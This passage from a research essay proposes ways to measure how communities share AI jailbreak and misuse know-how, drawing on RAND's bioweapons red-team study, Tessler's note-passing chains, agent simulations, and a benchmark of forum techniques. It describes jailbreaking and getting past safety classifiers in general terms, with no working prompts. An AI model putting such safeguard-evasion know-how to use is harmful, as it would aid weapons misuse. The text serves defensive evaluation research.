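Such a small study could have missed a substantial gain. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point and would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. Both estimates seem optimistic. One point was roughly the smallest observed difference that would have counted as significant, so a true difference of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference, so even for an observed difference of 0.22 to just reach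 significance, the study would have needed more than ten times as many teams.

Three extra teams, all with a model, got very different results depending on who was in them. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The third was skilled at jailbreaking and got the highest score, 5.24, but this is probably not strong evidence for the value of prompting know-how. Judging by the chat logs and the team's own account, it did well mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully and didn't need jailbreaks for the central parts of its plan.

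The high score is also less impressive because only four experts scored this plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. If its score had dropped by half a point, it would have fallen behind the best of the 12 main teams. Future studies should keep the chat logs, because a team that is good at prompting may succeed for other reasons.

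RAND's study covers only the community row of the two-by-two table. It estimates how much a model helps a team, but nobody worked alone, so it can't show whether a model helps a team more than it helps a lone person. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the findings should not be treated as conclusive and were more useful for shaping later research. The findings are also out of date. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that newer models do add to the danger and that safety assessments rely too much on the assumption that attackers lack hands-on knowledge.

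A new study could keep RAND's procedure and add lone participants, but it would take a lot of work, since each of RAND's plans took up to 240 hours and provided a single result. A small study of teams can still be worthwhile if it aims to find out what people tell each other. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also supports close observation. That pilot was too small for statistically significant results, but by watching people use the model, the researchers identified several points where controls might limit misuse without hindering beneficial use.

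### Chains of notes

In a chain, each participant works on a task for a limited time and then writes advice for the next. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) tried this with simple video games in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. They recruited 80 people online and arranged them in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar games, with two lives per game and almost no instructions.

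After each game, players wrote a message for the next person in the chain. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could edit, add to or delete. Part of their bonus depended on how well the next player did, so they had a reason to be helpful.

Players at the start of a chain completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later player completed about 1.5 more levels on average than the one before, so the eighth completed about ten more than the first. Later players also needed fewer moves to complete a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and players who had done well edited it the most.

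Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player and used about the same number of lives. Passing on written advice was about as good as having all the experience oneself. The eighth player in a chain had only two lives but benefited from the 14 that earlier players had used.

This comparison was not randomised. The lone players came from an earlier experiment on a different recruitment site, with different pay. Unlimited lives may have made them more willing to experiment. They also restarted from the last level they had reached, while every new player in a chain began at the first. Tessler and colleagues also caution that the editable message may itself have helped knowledge build up, and that separate messages might not work as well. When a player did badly, the advice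 usually stayed in the message, and the next player could recover.

Forum members who edit each other's jailbreaks do something very similar, so chains are an attractive way to study prompting know-how. Nobody seems to have published such a study on misuse, but one could work as follows. Everyone would do the same harmless computer task, with the model available in some chains and only the internet in others. The first person in each chain would have no notes, so the first people together would form an ordinary single-user trial. The last people would have a small community's accumulated advice. One experiment would therefore fill all four cells of the two-by-two table, and the positions in between would show how quickly the extra uplift appears.

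The model must stay the same throughout, or researchers won't be able to tell whether later participants did better because of the notes or because the model changed. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. Researchers could also change the safeguards on purpose, for example by blocking the best technique after the fourth person and counting how many more people it takes for the chain to recover. A single-user trial can't measure this.

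Chains are cheap if the task is short. Tessler and colleagues paid their 80 players about $640 in total before bonuses, for a little under an hour each. But the participants have to take turns, so a chain of eight would need eight days for a one-day task and more than a year for an eight-week laboratory course.

A chain is also much simpler than a real community. Each person hears from only one predecessor, whereas a forum member can choose among hundreds of posts. Researchers could make the test more realistic by having five people work at each stage and letting the next five vote on the notes they receive, but this would need five times as many people. Because each person's results depend on those of the people before them, 80 people in ten chains provide only ten independent results.

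### Simulated populations

A simulation could use AI agents in place of human users. Researchers would give each agent a level of skill, a budget of time and a task, and let the agents post to a private forum. They would run the same population with and without the forum, and with and without the model under test. With thousands of runs, they could study questions that are too expensive to test with people, such as what happens if only one user in 20 shares a discovery or if patches take ten days instead of one.

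Parts of such an evaluation already exist. Piet and colleagues simulated how novices and experienced users choose jailbreaks from a public list, and Clymer and colleagues simulated a developer's safeguards suddenly failing. Neither simulated a community whose members learn from each other.

An agent told to behave like a novice still has the underlying model's knowledge. It may recognise a wrong answer that would fool a beginner, or write clearer notes than a tired person would at the end of a day. If so, the simulation could exaggerate how well know-how spreads. The simulation also can't show whether someone would carry out the physical steps correctly.

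Researchers could check a simulation against human chains by adjusting the agents until they match the first two people in each chain, then testing whether the simulation predicts the eighth person's results. If it does, they could use it with more confidence for larger groups. Without such a check, a simulation can help researchers choose which factors to test on people, but it can't estimate human uplift.

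### Keeping forum material current

Briefings and simulations both need up-to-date know-how, and jailbreaks often stop working within days. A pack that researchers compiled at the start of an eight-week trial could be useless by the second week. They can avoid this by keeping the model and its safeguards unchanged throughout the trial, which measures how useful the know-how was on the day they collected it. Alternatively, they can let the safeguards change as usual and update the pack every week, which is closer to what someone who keeps returning to a forum experiences.

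Researchers could maintain a test set for regular use by collecting new posts every month and recording when each technique first appeared. They would group edited copies together, try each group on current models, and archive failed techniques for later retesting. The set should also include advice on choosing models and checking answers. Researchers could test this advice only with people, since it doesn't affect whether a model refuses.

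Newly collected techniques are particularly useful for testing because the developer hasn't seen them. Suppose 30 of 100 collected techniques work on a model, and the developer then patches it until only 5 do. The next month, evaluators collect 100 new techniques, and 22 of them work. The developer has fixed most of the working techniques it knew about, but the 22% success rate is a better guide to how often techniques from a forum will work for a reader. If the developer reported only the 5%, it would be reporting less than a quarter of the success rate for new techniques.

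A changing test set makes it harder to compare models over time, because a lower score could mean either that the model resists misuse better or that forum users shared weaker techniques that month. Researchers could keep a fixed part alongside the changing one and report both scores, with dates. Neither part would include techniques that groups keep private.

### Preventing the study from doing harm

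A study of how groups share misuse know-how deliberately creates the sharing that developers are trying to prevent. Harmless stand-in tasks remove much of the danger, but models rarely refuse them, so the study would not show how much shared jailbreaks help.

Researchers could test these groups more safely by making the model refuse something harmless. For example, they could set its classifiers to block all questions about baking bread, then ask participants to get a detailed recipe. Participants would have to get past real safeguards, but the answer would be safe. How well this represents real misuse would depend on whether the safeguards for bread were as strong as those for weapons. The techniques participants use could still be dangerous, because a jailbreak that works for bread may also work for other subjects.

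Researchers therefore need to control where participants work. Mouton and colleagues kept all research activity on a protected network, and teams could reach the models only through a custom chat interface. A chain or team study could similarly keep all notes and conversations on a closed server that participants can't copy from. Participants would still remember what they learned. Screening them helps, and so does giving the developer every working technique during the study, so that it can fix its public models before the participants leave.

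Controlling what participants write is harder, because their writing is the subject of the study. A reviewer could read each note before passing it on and remove anything that would be dangerous outside the study, but every deletion weakens the advice and makes sharing look less effective than it is. Researchers could record how much the reviewer removed at each stage, and treat the measured effect as a minimum if deletions were frequent. A form with fixed fields, such as which model to use and which answers to double-check, would make the review easier but would also stop participants from passing on anything the designers hadn't thought of.

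The final notes of a successful chain may be the most dangerous product of the study, because eight people have tested and edited them in turn and the researchers have measured how well they work. Few forum posts get that much testing. An edited briefing pack poses the same risk, and a simulated population could discover new techniques faster than people can review them. Before the study starts, the researchers should decide who may see this material, when they will delete it, and what kind of discovery would make them stop the study.

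Secrecy conflicts with good scientific practice. Under the guidelines, researchers should publish their study materials, including prompts, so that others can check and repeat the work. That is good advice for most AI trials, but here it would mean publishing the guide. As a compromise, Mouton and colleagues printed excerpts from the chats but altered the prompts to hide the method. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, including three that their researchers didn't expect to publish at all, for security or commercial reasons.

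The guidelines also describe verification by an independent party, which could be done without publication. An auditor with access to the closed server could confirm that the notes existed, that the scoring was fair and that the analysis produces the reported numbers. The researchers could then publish the success rates of all four groups, the number and size of the teams, the intraclass correlation and the dates of the models, but describe the techniques only by broad class.
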